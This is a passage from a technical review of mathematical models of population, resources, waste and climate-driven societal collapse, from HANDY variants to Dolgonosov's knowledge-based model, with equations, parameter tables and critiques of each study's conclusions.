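Here x is the population, y the renewable resources, z the stored reserves and w the non-renewable resources. In HANDY, w stood for stored wealth. The growth rate A and the consumption per person B both depend on r, the reserves per person. When r is low, A is negative and the population shrinks. C is the capacity of nature, h and g set how much people gain from each resource, and g′ can exceed g because some of what people extract goes to waste.

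In the new model, a worker's harvest saturates as nature becomes more abundant, whereas in HANDY it rises without limit. Each worker can harvest at most h a year, and even a huge population can take at most a fraction h of the remaining stock a year. The ecologist C. S. Holling used the same reasoning for predators, which can search only a limited area however much prey there is.

A steady state with people in it can exist only if

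C + B > h > B

where B is consumption per person at the level of reserves that keeps the population constant. The right-hand part, h > B, means that a worker with plenty of nature around must be able to harvest more than one person uses. The left-hand part protects nature. In a steady state people harvest exactly what they consume, which works out at a fraction h − B of the renewable stock each year. Nature can regrow by at most a fraction C, so h − B has to be smaller than C. Extraction must be productive enough to feed people but not so productive that it outruns regrowth.

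Non-renewable resources do not appear in the condition because they are gone by the time the society reaches a steady state. A larger initial stock raises the peak population and delays the collapse but does not prevent it. Shillor and Ali Kadhim reported that slower use of non-renewables led to much larger steady populations, but their formulas for the steady state do not contain the rate of use, so the gain they saw must be temporary.

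The runs show that the condition is necessary but not sufficient. C is 1 in all of them. The paper's consumption formula gives the values of B in the last two rows.

| h | B | Does the condition hold? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | No, h is below B | Collapse |
| 1 | 1.05 | No, by a narrow margin | Decline so slow that it can look like a steady state |
| 1 | 0.6 | Yes | Steady state |
| 1.9 | 1 | Yes | Reserves run out, then the population recovers and settles |
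| 2.13 | 1.22 | Yes | Endless cycles |
| 2.5 | 1.67 | Yes | Collapse |

The cycles arise when the steady state is unstable, which depends on how strongly births, deaths and consumption respond to reserves. In the last row the steady state is stable, but the society still dies out. It starts with very few people and untouched nature, grows far past the steady state and never returns to it. Tonnelier found the same dependence on the starting point in HANDY.

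Nature does not recover in that run either, this time because of the extraction rule. In HANDY, the pressure on each unit of nature depends on the number of people, so it eases as they die. With saturating extraction, it depends on the number of people per unit of nature, so it never eases if both shrink at the same rate. Badoual and colleagues calculate that nature must eventually rebound, but only after both stocks have fallen below a tiny constant added to avoid dividing zero by zero.

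### Lasting damage and late rescue

Badoual and colleagues then let the population reduce the capacity of nature, through pollution or by building on farmland:

C = 1/(1 + fx)

A larger f means more damage per person. They compared three cases: damage that heals as soon as the population falls, damage and healing that both lag behind the population, and damage that never heals. In the last case, the capacity stays at the level it has when the population first peaks.

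They applied all three to the society in the fourth row of the table, with f at 0.5. It recovered when the damage could heal, with or without a lag, and died out when the damage was permanent. Under the survival condition, with h at 1.9 and B at 1, C has to stay above 0.9, so a permanent loss of a tenth of nature's capacity is fatal. The society in the third row needs a capacity of only 0.4, and it dies out only when f is above about 1.5. The abstract's claim that permanent damage inevitably leads to collapse is therefore too strong. The runs better support the paper's conclusion that collapse is often unavoidable.

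The late rescue attempts start from the collapsing society in the last row. At time 13, with the collapse under way, Badoual and colleagues cut h from 2.5 to 1.4. Nature recovered, but the population still died out, as the condition predicts, because h was now below the consumption of 1.67. When they cut consumption to 1 at the same time, the society reached a steady state. A slightly later intervention, or a slightly higher h, would have failed.

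More surprisingly, the rescued society did not collapse when the modellers restored the original extraction and consumption at time 60. These policies had caused collapse in a society growing quickly on untouched nature and non-renewable resources, but they were safe for a small population that had already used up the non-renewables. Badoual and colleagues acknowledge that the rescue might mean hardship for a generation or more. Their model has no real units, so time 13 does not correspond to any date.

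### Climate and carbon uptake

*Carbon, Climate, and Collapse* (Savitsky, Burnett and Beckage, 2025) connects HANDY to a simple climate model. The modelled society has no pay gap and starts in 1850 with 100 workers and 25 non-workers. Its carbon emissions are proportional to its stored wealth. The carbon warms the planet, which reduces both nature's capacity to regrow and how much carbon ecosystems absorb. Less absorption leads to more warming, but a shrinking economy emits less carbon.

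They did not fit the model to data. Instead they ran it for 1,000 years with each of 648 combinations of four parameters:

| Parameter | Range | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon intensity: billion tons of carbon emitted per eco-dollar of wealth per year | 0 to 1 | 6 |
| Warming at which nature stops regrowing | 1 to 5 °C | 6 |
| Shape of the decline in carbon uptake with warming | Steep, straight or late | 3 |
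| Maximum carbon uptake per eco-dollar of nature per year | 0 to 0.01 | 6 |

A carbon intensity of about 0.4 reproduces total real-world emissions since 1850. In the study, a society has collapsed when its population falls below one person. Only the runs with no emissions reached a steady state. In every other run, the population peaked around 2100 and the workers died out between 2394 and 2850, in 2544 on average. The date depended most on carbon intensity and on how much warming nature could tolerate.

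| Warming that nature tolerates | Carbon intensity 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 2467 | 2421 | 2428 |
| 2.6 °C | 2655 | 2498 | 2424 |
| 5 °C | 2845 | 2667 | 2592 |

These dates make the danger look more remote than it is in the model, because most of the time to collapse is the time a starving population takes to die out completely. If 100 workers multiply at HANDY's full rate from 1850, there are about 15,000 by 2100. Even if they then decline at the fastest possible rate, 4 per cent a year, the last one dies around 2340. Defining collapse as, for example, the loss of half the population would give much earlier dates.

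In the model, ecosystems that tolerated more warming led to a hotter planet, because a larger population lasted longer and emitted more carbon before it collapsed. When ecosystems tolerated only a little warming, the society collapsed early and stopped emitting. Savitsky and colleagues warn that people could mistake the extra time before collapse for sustainability.

Savitsky and colleagues conclude mainly that any emissions above net zero lead to collapse, but the carbon intensities they sampled largely guarantee this result. With HANDY's usual capacity of 100 eco-dollars, ecosystems can absorb at most 1 billion tons of carbon a year. An equal society at HANDY's largest steady state has about 250 eco-dollars of wealth, so the lowest non-zero carbon intensity, 0.2, produces 50 billion tons a year, about five times current fossil fuel emissions. A society with very small emissions might survive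 because nature could absorb them, but the study has no runs between 0 and 0.2. Carbon intensity also never falls during a run. Savitsky and colleagues expect that a decline would only delay the collapse unless net emissions reached zero.

### Soft and hard limits on waste

In a model of waste, Gazeau (2026), in *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System*, distinguishes a level of activity at which waste stops growth from a higher one at which nature and technology can no longer process the waste at all. The core of the model has two equations:

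dW/dt = bN − mW/(k + W)
dN/dt = rN(1 − W/W_c)

N is the level of human activity, which can stand for population or the size of the economy, and W is the stock of harmful waste. Each unit of activity produces b units of waste per unit of time. The processing rate rises with W but never exceeds m, and it is half of m when W equals k. Activity grows when W is below the critical level W_c and shrinks when W is above it.

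Gazeau's example sets b at 1, m at 10, k at 5 and W_c at 8. At the critical waste level, processing removes 10 × 8/13 = 6.15 units per unit of time. An activity of 6.15 produces exactly that much, which makes it the soft threshold. The hard threshold is 10, where waste production equals the maximum processing rate. If activity stays fixed, the waste ends up at these levels:

| Fixed activity | Final waste level | Effect on growth if activity could respond |
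|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | Growth continues |
| 6 | 7.5 | Growth almost stops |
| 6.15 | 8 | No growth |
| 8 | 20 | Activity shrinks |
| 9 | 45 | Activity shrinks |
| 10 | Rises without limit | Activity shrinks |

When activity does respond to waste, it settles at 6.15 wherever it starts. If it starts at 12, waste production exceeds any possible processing, so waste rises past 8. Activity then shrinks until waste is back down to 8, by which time activity is below 10. With r at 0.3, the swings die out over several cycles of about 14 time units each. Society can therefore cross the hard limit only briefly, because the rising waste reduces activity.

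A lasting breach can occur only if that feedback breaks. This can happen if growth responds to waste late or not at all, or if something outside the model sets the level of activity. If an outside force holds activity at 12 and waste starts at 2, waste reaches the critical level after 0.85 time units and then rises without limit. Assuming that waste is processed at full capacity gives an estimate of 3 time units, which is far too long because processing is slow while there is little waste.

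Gazeau notes that a delay could make the steady state unstable but does not calculate how long the delay would have to be. With the numbers in the example, a standard stability calculation gives about 1.4 time units, a tenth of a cycle. If growth responds to the waste level from at least that long ago, activity keeps growing after waste has passed 8 and keeps shrinking after waste has fallen back below 8, so small swings grow instead of dying out.

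Recycling raises both thresholds but does not remove them. If people recover 40 per cent of the waste before it does harm, the soft threshold rises from 6.15 to 10.26 and the hard one from 10 to 16.67. Gazeau treats the processing limit as fixed in this example but points out that waste can lower it. For instance, antibiotic residues harm the microbes that break down much of the other waste.

The model is not calibrated, and it does not show that waste will limit the real economy before resources do. A regrowing resource also limits activity, to the level that uses up its maximum regrowth, and this limit can be above or below the soft waste threshold. Gazeau acknowledges that pollution economists had already found closely related and more general results.

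## Population models with a warming planet, 2017 to 2026

In Gazeau's model, waste holds back growth directly. In the models in this section, the waste is CO2, and it acts through temperature. A society burns fuel, and the energy lets it raise more children or keep more people alive. Burning the fuel also emits CO2, which warms the planet, and the warming raises the death rate or damages the land that feeds people. The harm lags behind the immediate benefit of the energy because warming depends on all the CO2 that has built up so far. The climate version of HANDY has the same two feedback loops, with emissions that depend on stored wealth.

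### A carbon cycle with people in it

*Sustainability, collapse and oscillations of global climate, population and economy* (Nitzbon, Heitzig and Parlitz, 2017) uses a model with five stocks. Three are carbon in land plants and soils (L), in the air (A) and in fossil fuels (G). The other two are population (P) and physical capital (K).

dL/dt = (l₀ − l_T T) √(A/Σ) L − (a₀ + a_T T) L − B
dA/dt = −dL/dt + F + d(M − mA)
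dG/dt = −F
dP/dt = P [2pWW_P/(W² + W_P²) − q/W]
dK/dt = iY − kK

Land carbon grows through photosynthesis and shrinks through decay and harvest, B. More CO2 in the air helps plants, but warming slows photosynthesis and speeds up decay. Carbon that leaves the land enters the air, A, as do fossil emissions, F, and the air exchanges carbon with the upper ocean, M. (The main text omits F from the second line, but the appendix includes it.) The model calculates temperature directly as T = A/Σ, where Σ is the land area, so warming follows CO2 immediately and in proportion, on an artificial scale rather than in degrees.

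In the last two lines, Y is economic output, which is proportional to energy use, and W is well-being, which is consumption per person plus a possible contribution from healthy land. The birth rate peaks at 4 per cent a year when W is $2,000 and falls on either side. The death rate is $20 divided by W, or 1 per cent at $2,000.

With these numbers, births and deaths balance at only one level of well-being, about $756 per person per year. Richer people have fewer children, but their death rate also falls, and births exceed deaths at every higher level of well-being. The model's population can therefore reach a steady state only if it is poor, whatever the technology.

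| Part of the model | Source of the values |
|---|---|
| Carbon stocks and flows | Estimates by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Birth and death curves | Regressions on World Bank data for individual countries |
| Investment, output per unit of energy | World Bank averages |
| Wear of capital, energy content of fuels | Earlier studies |
| Output per ton of harvested biomass | An estimate from farm and harvest data with high uncertainty, also varied |
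| Productivity of fossil energy | Chosen to match roughly 250 years of extraction |
| Productivity of biomass energy, value of nature to well-being | No estimate, varied freely |

The uncertain values in the lower rows turn out to decide whether the modelled society survives.

### Sustainability, collapse and oscillation

Without people, the carbon cycle in this model has two stable steady states. One is a forested planet with 72 per cent of the pre-industrial carbon on land, and the other is a desert with none. Between them is an unstable steady state at 54 per cent. The present distribution of carbon is already on the desert side of the unstable state, so the modelled forests would die even if people stopped interfering today. Nitzbon and colleagues do not emphasise this result, because the model without people also fails to reproduce how the carbon stocks have changed since industrialisation.

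They then added a society that lives on biomass alone and starts with 500,000 people.

| Output per ton of biomass | Contribution of nature to well-being | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | None | Peak of about 1 billion after 600 years, empty desert after about 1,200 |
| Half the best estimate | None | Steady population of about 200 million after 400 years |
| A hundredth of the best estimate | Large | Cycles of about 2,000 years, with a peak of about 500 million |

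The society with the more productive economy dies out because its harvest feeds more people, who then harvest more. In the equations, the number of people that a given stock of land carbon can support rises with the 2.5th power of output per ton. Halving output per ton therefore cuts the population to less than a fifth and the harvest to about a third, which spares the forest.

Nitzbon and colleagues prefer the second row as a description of the past, because a population of 200 million is close to medieval estimates and no global collapse has happened. This choice is a calibration, since they rejected the best estimate for giving the wrong history. The oscillations occur in only a very small region of the parameter map.

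### Opposite fates that look alike for 800 years

The full model adds fossil fuels and capital. Nitzbon and colleagues kept the productivity of fossil energy fixed and changed only that of biomass.

| Biomass productivity, relative to fossil | Biomass share of energy at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Peak after about 300 years, then slow decline to near extinction by year 2000 of the run |
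| 5 per cent | About 15 per cent | Fossil fuels run out, about 10 billion people remain |
| 11 per cent | About a third | Slow decline, then a crash at about year 800, desert and extinction |

In the last two runs, population, capital and output follow similar paths for about 800 years, rising to a peak and then slowly declining. One society then levels off, while the other falls to very low numbers within about 200 years. Both come to depend on biomass as fossil fuels run down, but the society that collapses takes so much that it pushes the land past its tipping point.

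World3's runs also hardly differed before 2020, but these two runs stay similar for centuries, then end with 10 billion people in one and none in the other. A modeller who fitted only population and output could match 800 years of data without knowing which run it came from. Land carbon and temperature do differ between the runs. In the one that ends in extinction, vegetation keeps shrinking and the planet keeps warming from year 300 to year 800, so measuring both would give about five centuries of warning.

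Warming plays a limited part in the crash. The model includes no deaths from heat and no damage to capital. Overharvesting turns the land into desert, and fossil emissions alone never did so at any productivity that Nitzbon and colleagues tried.

They conclude that neither fossil fuels nor biomass is likely to support several billion people for long, and that only extensive renewable energy, combined with lower demand, may do so. Their middle run is hard to reconcile with this, since it supports 10 billion people indefinitely, though on about $750 a year each. The model contains no renewable energy, so they could not use it to test their remedy. It also holds every parameter fixed for 2,000 years, whereas the parameters would change in any real society.

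### Frank's four trajectories

The astrophysicist Adam Frank came to the same problem through the search for life on other planets. If many civilisations burn fuel, the resulting warming may be a common stage in their history. Frank and Woody Sullivan of the University of Washington had proposed treating it with predator-prey mathematics, and *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective* (2013) sketches one path that ends in collapse and one that is sustainable. *The Anthropocene Generalized* (Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2018) expresses the idea in equations.

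One equation tracks the population and another the state of the planet, such as its average temperature. Using resources increases the population but pushes the planet away from its original state, and this lowers the carrying capacity, as Frank explained in Scientific American's *Alien Anthropocene*. The society can also switch from a high-impact energy source, such as oil, to a low-impact one, such as sunlight. University of Rochester's *Alien apocalypse* describes four outcomes:

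| Trajectory | What happens |
|---|---|
| Die-off | Population overshoots, then settles at a fraction of its peak |
| Sustainability | Population and temperature level off after a timely switch |
| Collapse without a switch | Population peaks and drops steeply |
| Collapse with a switch | Conditions improve after the switch, then the population collapses anyway |

In many die-off runs as much as 70 per cent of the population died, and Frank told Scientific American that some runs reached a steady state only after 90 per cent had. The last trajectory most resembles Nitzbon's look-alike runs. According to Popular Science's *Could astrobiology research convince us to fight climate change?*, its graph looks like a soft landing for a long time. The switch comes too late because feedback keeps altering the planet after people have stopped driving the change. *Anthropocene-Generalized* (2020), a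 short unpublished draft by Savitch, Frank and colleagues, lists this runaway feedback as the most complex of three versions of the model, after versions with one and two energy sources.

Accounts differ on how often each outcome occurs in the model. Vice reported that die-off was the most common, but Frank told the writer of an online summary, *How do we know there is such a thing as a long-term...*, that sustainability, die-off and collapse were about equally likely. These shares depend on which parameter values the researchers sampled, so they are not the probabilities of each outcome for Earth. The team also drew partly on the account of a collapse on Easter Island, which later evidence has largely overturned.

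### Population growth against climate change

The 2018 planet had an abstract "state". Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, replaced it with an energy-balance model, which calculates temperature from the sunlight a planet absorbs and the heat it radiates. The population equation is

dN/dt = min[R₀N(1 + (P − P₀)/ΔP), R₀(N_max − N)] − R₀N((T − T₀)/ΔT)²

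and CO2 rises by dP/dt = CN. Here P is the concentration of CO2, C is the amount that each person adds per year, and P₀ and T₀ are the starting CO2 and temperature. The min function picks the smaller of two growth terms. The first is exponential growth that speeds up as CO2 rises, because the model uses CO2 as a measure of technology. The second shrinks to zero as the population nears the carrying capacity, N_max.

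The last term is the loss from warming. ΔT is the temperature tolerance, here the warming at which the loss equals the original growth rate, R₀. (In the knowledge-based model of 2020, the tolerance is instead the warming that doubles the loss term.) When the second growth term is in force, births and losses balance at

N = N_max / (1 + ((T − T₀)/ΔT)²)

so warming equal to the tolerance halves the population that the planet can hold.

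Savitch (2020), in the undergraduate thesis behind the paper, gives the values for Earth.

| Parameter | Value | How Savitch and colleagues set it |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying capacity, N_max | 20 billion | Assumed |
| Original growth rate, R₀ | 0.5 per cent a year | Tuned to population data |
| Temperature tolerance, ΔT | 5 °C | Taken from the range of warming in climate projections |
| CO2 rise that doubles growth, ΔP | 30 ppm | Order-of-magnitude guess |
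| CO2 added per million people per year, C | 0.000275 ppm | Adjusted to match the temperature record |

The simulated population and temperature follow the records from 1820 closely, but partly for the wrong reasons. The model holds emissions per person constant, so it adds roughly 30 ppm of CO2 by 1900, whereas the real rise was about 12 ppm. At 420 ppm, the technology bonus alone would make the population grow by 2.8 per cent a year, and only the cap of 20 billion people keeps growth below 1 per cent. The recent slowdown in the model therefore results from crowding, whereas demographers attribute it to smaller families.

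Savitch and colleagues then reduced the problem to a few ratios. The most important is the forcing ratio,

γ = D C N_max / (R₀ ΔT)

where D is the warming per ppm of CO2 at the start. It compares how fast the climate can change with how fast the population grows. A planet with 20 billion people adds 5.5 ppm a year, which at about 0.0088 °C per ppm uses up the 5 °C tolerance in about 103 years. The population's growth time, 1/R₀, is 200 years. Dividing 200 by 103 gives 1.94, the published value for Earth. When γ is well above 1, warming stops growth before the population gets near the carrying capacity. When it is well below 1, the population fills the planet first.

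No run of the model ends in a steady state with a surviving population. Nothing in the model removes CO2 from the air, so any remaining population keeps warming the planet until it dies out. The model can only show what ends growth and how quickly the population then declines.

### Starting CO2 and distance from the star

The forcing ratio depends mainly on how much CO2 the planet had before anyone burned fuel, because warming follows the logarithm of CO2 and so depends on the proportional increase. Under the paper's approximation, adding 100 ppm to 284 ppm raises CO2 by about a third and warms the planet by about 1.2 °C, while adding 100 ppm to 5,500 ppm warms it by about 0.07 °C.

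| Distance from the star (Earth = 1) | Starting CO2 | Forcing ratio | Peak population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 | About 9 ppm | 181 | About a thousandth of the carrying capacity |
| 1.029 | About 5,500 ppm | 0.25 | 89 per cent |
| 1.06 | About 24,000 ppm | 0.09 | More than 98 per cent |

Distance from the star matters indirectly, because a planet further out needs more CO2 to be equally warm. When Savitch and colleagues kept CO2 at 284 ppm and moved the planet between 0.98 and 1.02 AU, the ratio changed only from 2.4 to 2.7. The outer planet's population peaked at 10.5 billion and halved over the next two centuries.

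They ran the model across 100 distances and starting temperatures and found that warming cut growth short on most habitable planets. Most populations lost a fifth of their peak within a few centuries, and those on hot inner planets within decades. However, they had excluded planets with more than 5,000 ppm of CO2, reasoning that complex animals could not evolve there. On those planets, the population would have filled the available space before warming cut its growth short. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether this limit holds for life elsewhere.

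The length of the decline also depends on tolerance, and is usually a century or less when tolerance is below 5 °C. At 10 °C it averages 384 years, although 22 per cent of runs still decline within 200. The population falls fastest at intermediate forcing ratios, where technology increases it quickly before warming takes effect. Savitch and colleagues place Earth in this region.

That placement is fragile because γ is proportional to an assumed carrying capacity. Lowering that capacity from 20 billion to 10 billion would reduce γ to 0.97, just below the threshold. The 2020 draft did use 10 billion, but with a different growth formula, and it compared warming with the birth rate rather than the growth rate. Its ratio for Earth works out to about 0.12, which is low risk under the draft's own rule. Both versions tracked the same two centuries of data, so the data cannot show which side of the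 threshold Earth is on until the population approaches one of the limits.

### When opinion, policy and technology respond

Savitch and colleagues deliberately left out any response to warming. Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022) focused almost entirely on that response in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*. Their model has no equation for births and deaths. It starts from a projection in which emissions almost double by 2100 without climate policy, and calculates how much public opinion, individual behaviour, carbon prices and cheaper technology reduce them.

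Eight feedbacks link these parts. For example, people tend to adopt the opinions of those around them, and clean technology becomes cheaper as more of it is built. Warming can increase support for climate policy, but people may judge the weather only against the previous eight years. An ordinary cold spell then seems unusually cold, and opponents take it as evidence that they are right. This is another way a limit can take effect late, because people do not recognise the warning.

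Moore and colleagues partly calibrated the model on opinion surveys and carbon prices in nine rich countries from 2013 to 2020, and on Sweden, where carbon pricing had cut emissions by an estimated 12.5 per cent by 2005. They then ran it 100,000 times with different parameter values and sorted the results into five groups.

| Pathway | Share of runs | Emissions and policy | Warming in the 2090s |
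|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48.4 per cent | Emissions peak in the early 2030s and reach zero by 2080 | 2.3 °C |
| Aggressive action | 28.2 per cent | Zero emissions by 2060 | 1.8 °C |
| Technical challenges | 18.0 per cent | Policy like the modal path, but weak and expensive technology | 3.0 °C |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6 per cent | Emissions peak around 2050 | 3.1 °C |
| Little and late | 1.8 per cent | Strict policy only after 2080 | 3.6 °C |

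Warming relative to 1880–1910 stayed below 2 °C in 28 per cent of the runs, but no group of runs met the 1.5 °C target. Even the warmest group stayed below the 3.9 °C projected without policy. The exact shares are less reliable than the general pattern, because Moore and colleagues had no data to constrain half of the 22 parameters and assumed that Swedish costs apply elsewhere.

These results undermine the assumption of constant emissions per person, on which the collapse in Savitch's model depends. They do not show that society is safe, because the model that produced them cannot represent a collapse. In that model, warming affects the economy only by changing emissions, by about 3 per cent per degree in the central estimate, and causes no deaths. Savitch's model includes deaths from warming but no human response to it.

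### A climate with two steady states of its own

In all of these models, a given amount of CO2 eventually leads to a single temperature. *Conceptualizing World-Earth System resilience* (2022) adds a tipping point to a model of two regions with separate populations and capital, but as an assumed function. Chavez, Rombouts and Ghil (2026), in *A stable hothouse triggered by a tipping mechanism*, instead derived one from two physical processes. Their model contains no people and takes emissions as given. Its temperature equation is

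c dT/dt = Q₀(1 − pα_L(T) − (1 − p)α_O(T)) − κ(T − T_κ) + a ln(C_A/C₀)

The first term is the sunlight that land and ocean absorb, where p is the share of land and α_L and α_O are the fractions of light that land and ocean reflect. The second is the heat the planet radiates, and the third is the greenhouse effect of atmospheric carbon, C_A. If the reflected fractions were constant, the steady temperature would rise with the logarithm of CO2, as in Savitch's approximation.

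In this model, once warming passes about 3.5 °C (a temperature of about 290 K), algae growing on ice and snow darken the land, so it absorbs more sunlight and warms further. Heat also kills vegetation, which then takes up less carbon. Together these feedbacks allow a second stable steady state, the hothouse. With emissions of 21 billion tons of carbon a year, the hothouse temperature is 22.7 °C, compared with 13.4 °C before industrialisation.

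| Constant emissions, billion tons of carbon a year | Intact vegetation | Vegetation degraded by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 16.5 | Present type of climate only | Present type of climate only |
| 16.5 to 21.5 | Either climate | Either climate |
| 21.5 to 31.5 | Either climate | Hothouse only |
| Above 31.5 | Hothouse only | Hothouse only |

Emissions in 2022 were about 11.6 billion tons. Where both climates are possible, which one the planet has depends on its history. If emissions rise past 31.5 billion tons a year with vegetation intact, the planet jumps to the hothouse climate and stays there until emissions fall below 16.5 billion. This dependence on history, called hysteresis, gives a physical basis for the collapse after a late switch in Frank's model.

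Of the four standard emissions scenarios that Chavez and colleagues tried, only the highest, RCP 8.5, pushed the model past its tipping point. Under that scenario, temperature departs from that of conventional climate models in 2085 and climbs to 26.5 °C. They date the loss of the present steady state to 2055, but elsewhere they say emissions are still slightly below the threshold in 2085.

Their description of the jump as apparently irreversible is also doubtful. They write that a return would need emissions well below zero, but with vegetation held fixed, their diagrams show the hothouse state disappearing when emissions fall below 16.5 billion tons a year. The claim could be true only if the damage to vegetation were lasting. The model's deep ocean can also absorb unlimited carbon, which is why constant emissions can lead to a steady state.

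The model's temperatures since 1880 fit observations better than those of most of the 42 large climate models it was compared with. But the record covers only the present type of climate, so the match does not test the model's hothouse state. Both steady states persisted under one-at-a-time changes to 37 of the 39 parameters. The exceptions were the highest and lowest reflectivity of the land, which algae affect by darkening it. The large climate models do not include this darkening. One of them reached a hothouse at 16 times the present CO2, but without a jump.

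If the second steady state is real, simple temperature laws greatly underestimate the harm beyond the threshold. At emissions of 21 billion tons a year, the hothouse has 617 ppm of CO2 and is 9.3 °C warmer than the pre-industrial climate, whereas Savitch's logarithmic approximation gives about 3.1 °C of warming at that CO2 level. In Savitch's population equation, the loss grows with the square of the warming, so the difference raises it from 0.2 to 1.7 per cent of the population a year. Calibration on past temperatures cannot reveal this gap, because the two laws match over the whole temperature record so far.

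## The knowledge-based model of 2020: its equations

In Savitch's model, CO2 itself measures technology, so a society can never learn to do without fuel. Boris Dolgonosov's model gives knowledge its own equation. Knowledge makes the population grow, and enough knowledge replaces fossil fuel. Both effects depend on how many people are alive to produce knowledge and keep it in use.

### Earlier versions

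Dolgonosov and V. I. Naidenov published the first version of the model in 2006. According to *A knowledge-based model of civilization under climate change* (Dolgonosov, 2020), the 2006 version linked knowledge to population on a planet with limited resources. It assumed that the environment never changes and that people never lose knowledge.

Askar Akaev and Viktor Sadovnichii modified the model in 2010 by adding delays for the time it takes people to reach childbearing age, basic technologies to spread and the environment to respond to human pressure. In *Вызовы глобального демографического перехода и неотложность стратегических решений*, Akaev and Akaeva (2011) explain that the carrying capacity rises with technology and falls as people degrade the environment. The simulated population overshoots and returns to about 5.2 billion, either smoothly or in shrinking swings. Akaev and Akaeva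 rule out a complete collapse in advance because they expect humanity to act rationally.

Mustafa Aral then added a loss from warming in *Climate change and persistent high temperatures* (2014), subtracting a term that grows with the square of temperature relative to its 1880 level. He took future temperatures from a climate study in which CO2 peaks at 450 parts per million and emissions then stop. With a capacity of 7 billion, the population collapsed after about 2100 under all four sets of parameters he tried.

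Three of the four sets stabilised when Aral scaled the temperatures down to 90 per cent, and three did when he raised the capacity to 8 billion. The outcome therefore depended on an assumed number. His temperatures came from outside the model, so a shrinking population did not slow the warming. He warned that nobody can validate such forecasts, which makes them "more a matter of faith than a fact".

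Dolgonosov (2016), in *Knowledge production and world population dynamics*, left out climate and estimated that at most a tenth of new knowledge is technological. If the share stays that low, population peaks at 9 billion in the middle of this century and falls to 5 billion or lower over several centuries. In the 2020 model, a surviving population settles at more than 10 billion. This is more than twice the 2016 level, so the long-run population depends heavily on how Dolgonosov built the model.

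### Knowledge and population growth

The 2020 model starts from the assumption that each person produces knowledge at the same constant rate, w. If q is all the knowledge ever produced and N is the population, then

dq/dt = wN

Dolgonosov measures knowledge in books of the kind kept by the Library of Congress. In his best-fitting version, a billion people produce about 170,000 books' worth a year, or one book for every 6,000 people.

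The next equation describes how that output speeds up or slows down. He derives it from the principle of least action, which physicists use to find the path of a moving body:

d²q/dt² = k(dq/dt)²(1 − b dq/dt) − l dq/dt

Here k sets how strongly new knowledge speeds up further production, b is a brake that stands for environmental limits, and l is a loss that acts like friction. Replacing dq/dt with wN gives an equation for population:

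dN/dt = kwN²(1 − bwN) − lN

The growth term rises with the square of the population, the braking term with its cube, and the loss term in proportion to it. Dolgonosov compares these to a driving force, a restoring force and friction. The analogy gives the equation its form but is not evidence that societies follow it. The evidence for the squared term is the hyperbolic growth of world population until the last quarter of the twentieth century.

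The brake depends on active knowledge, Q, the knowledge in use and held by living people:

b = b_s(1 − e^(−aQ))

A society with little knowledge does little damage to its environment, so the model puts no brake on its growth. In the best-fitting version, the brake reaches 63 per cent of its full strength, b_s, when knowledge reaches about 14.5 million books. At full strength, it stops all growth when the population reaches 1/(b_s w), or about 10.8 billion people. Knowledge never raises this ceiling, whereas new technology expanded the carrying capacity in Akaev and Sadovnichii's version.

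The loss term also creates a threshold below which the population dies out. When the population is small, the brake hardly matters and the equation reduces to dN/dt = kwN² − lN, the city equation that Yakovenko discussed, which has an unstable steady state. Even without warming, the fitted values put that state at about 300 million people. Yet humanity grew for thousands of years from a few million, so the loss rate cannot always have had its present value. The simulation starts in 1650 with about 600 million people, already above the threshold. If the population later falls below it, it cannot recover, however much the planet cools.

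### Active knowledge

Active knowledge grows with production and shrinks as people forget it or it falls out of use:

dQ/dt = wN − Q/(hN)

The average lifespan of knowledge, hN, is proportional to population. Dolgonosov reasons that more people can keep more knowledge in use. With the fitted h of about 31 years per billion people, knowledge lasts about 31 years in a world of 1 billion and about 240 years in a world of 7.7 billion.

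If the population stays constant, knowledge production and loss eventually balance at Q = whN². A population half the size sustains only a quarter as much knowledge, because it produces half as much and keeps it half as long. In an earlier model by Ghirlanda and colleagues, which Dolgonosov cites, people lose a fixed fraction of their culture each year, so halving the population only halves the culture.

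The idea behind Dolgonosov's rule is plausible for skills that people pass on in person. Libraries and digital archives can preserve knowledge through a fall in population, but the model treats unused knowledge as dead and cannot revive it. Dolgonosov gives no data for the exact proportion between lifespan and population, although the equation for the fossil share depends heavily on it.

### From people to warming and losses

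The model calculates total energy use from population alone:

E = 0.662 N^1.5

E is in billions of tonnes of oil equivalent a year, and N is in billions. Doubling the population multiplies energy use by 2.8, so a larger population also uses more energy per head. For 7.4 billion people the formula gives 13.3 billion tonnes, almost exactly the 2016 figure. Dolgonosov fitted the formula to data from decades when population and incomes were both rising, so the fit provides no evidence that it holds for a shrinking population.

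The share of that energy from fossil fuels is

f = f₀e^(−cQ²)

With the fitted values, the share starts at 96 per cent and falls slowly at first, then quickly.

| Active knowledge, million books | Fossil share of energy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 87 per cent |
| 100 | 66 per cent |
| 150 | 41 per cent |
| 200 | 21 per cent |
| 300 | 3 per cent |

Each billion tonnes of fossil fuel adds 0.22 parts per million (ppm) of CO2 to the air, a figure taken from a plot of CO2 against total fuel burned. About 0.37 ppm would be added if none of the gas were absorbed, so this figure already allows for much of the uptake by land and sea. The model then removes the added CO2 by a slow power law. The fraction left after t years is

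G = (1 + t/τ_C)^(−0.235)

Dolgonosov first set τ_C to 2.3 years to match this curve to detailed carbon-cycle models. With that value, 41 per cent of a CO2 release remains in the air after a century and 24 per cent after a thousand years. The fitted civilisation model uses a τ_C of about 114 years, which leaves 86 and 59 per cent after the same periods. He attributes the change to starting the CO2 calculation in 1800. The larger value also avoids counting most of the early absorption twice.

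Under either value, constant emissions make CO2 rise without limit, because removal keeps slowing. The model can therefore reach a lasting steady state only if the fossil share falls practically to zero.

Warming follows the logarithm of CO2:

ΔT = 3.39 ln(C/C₀)

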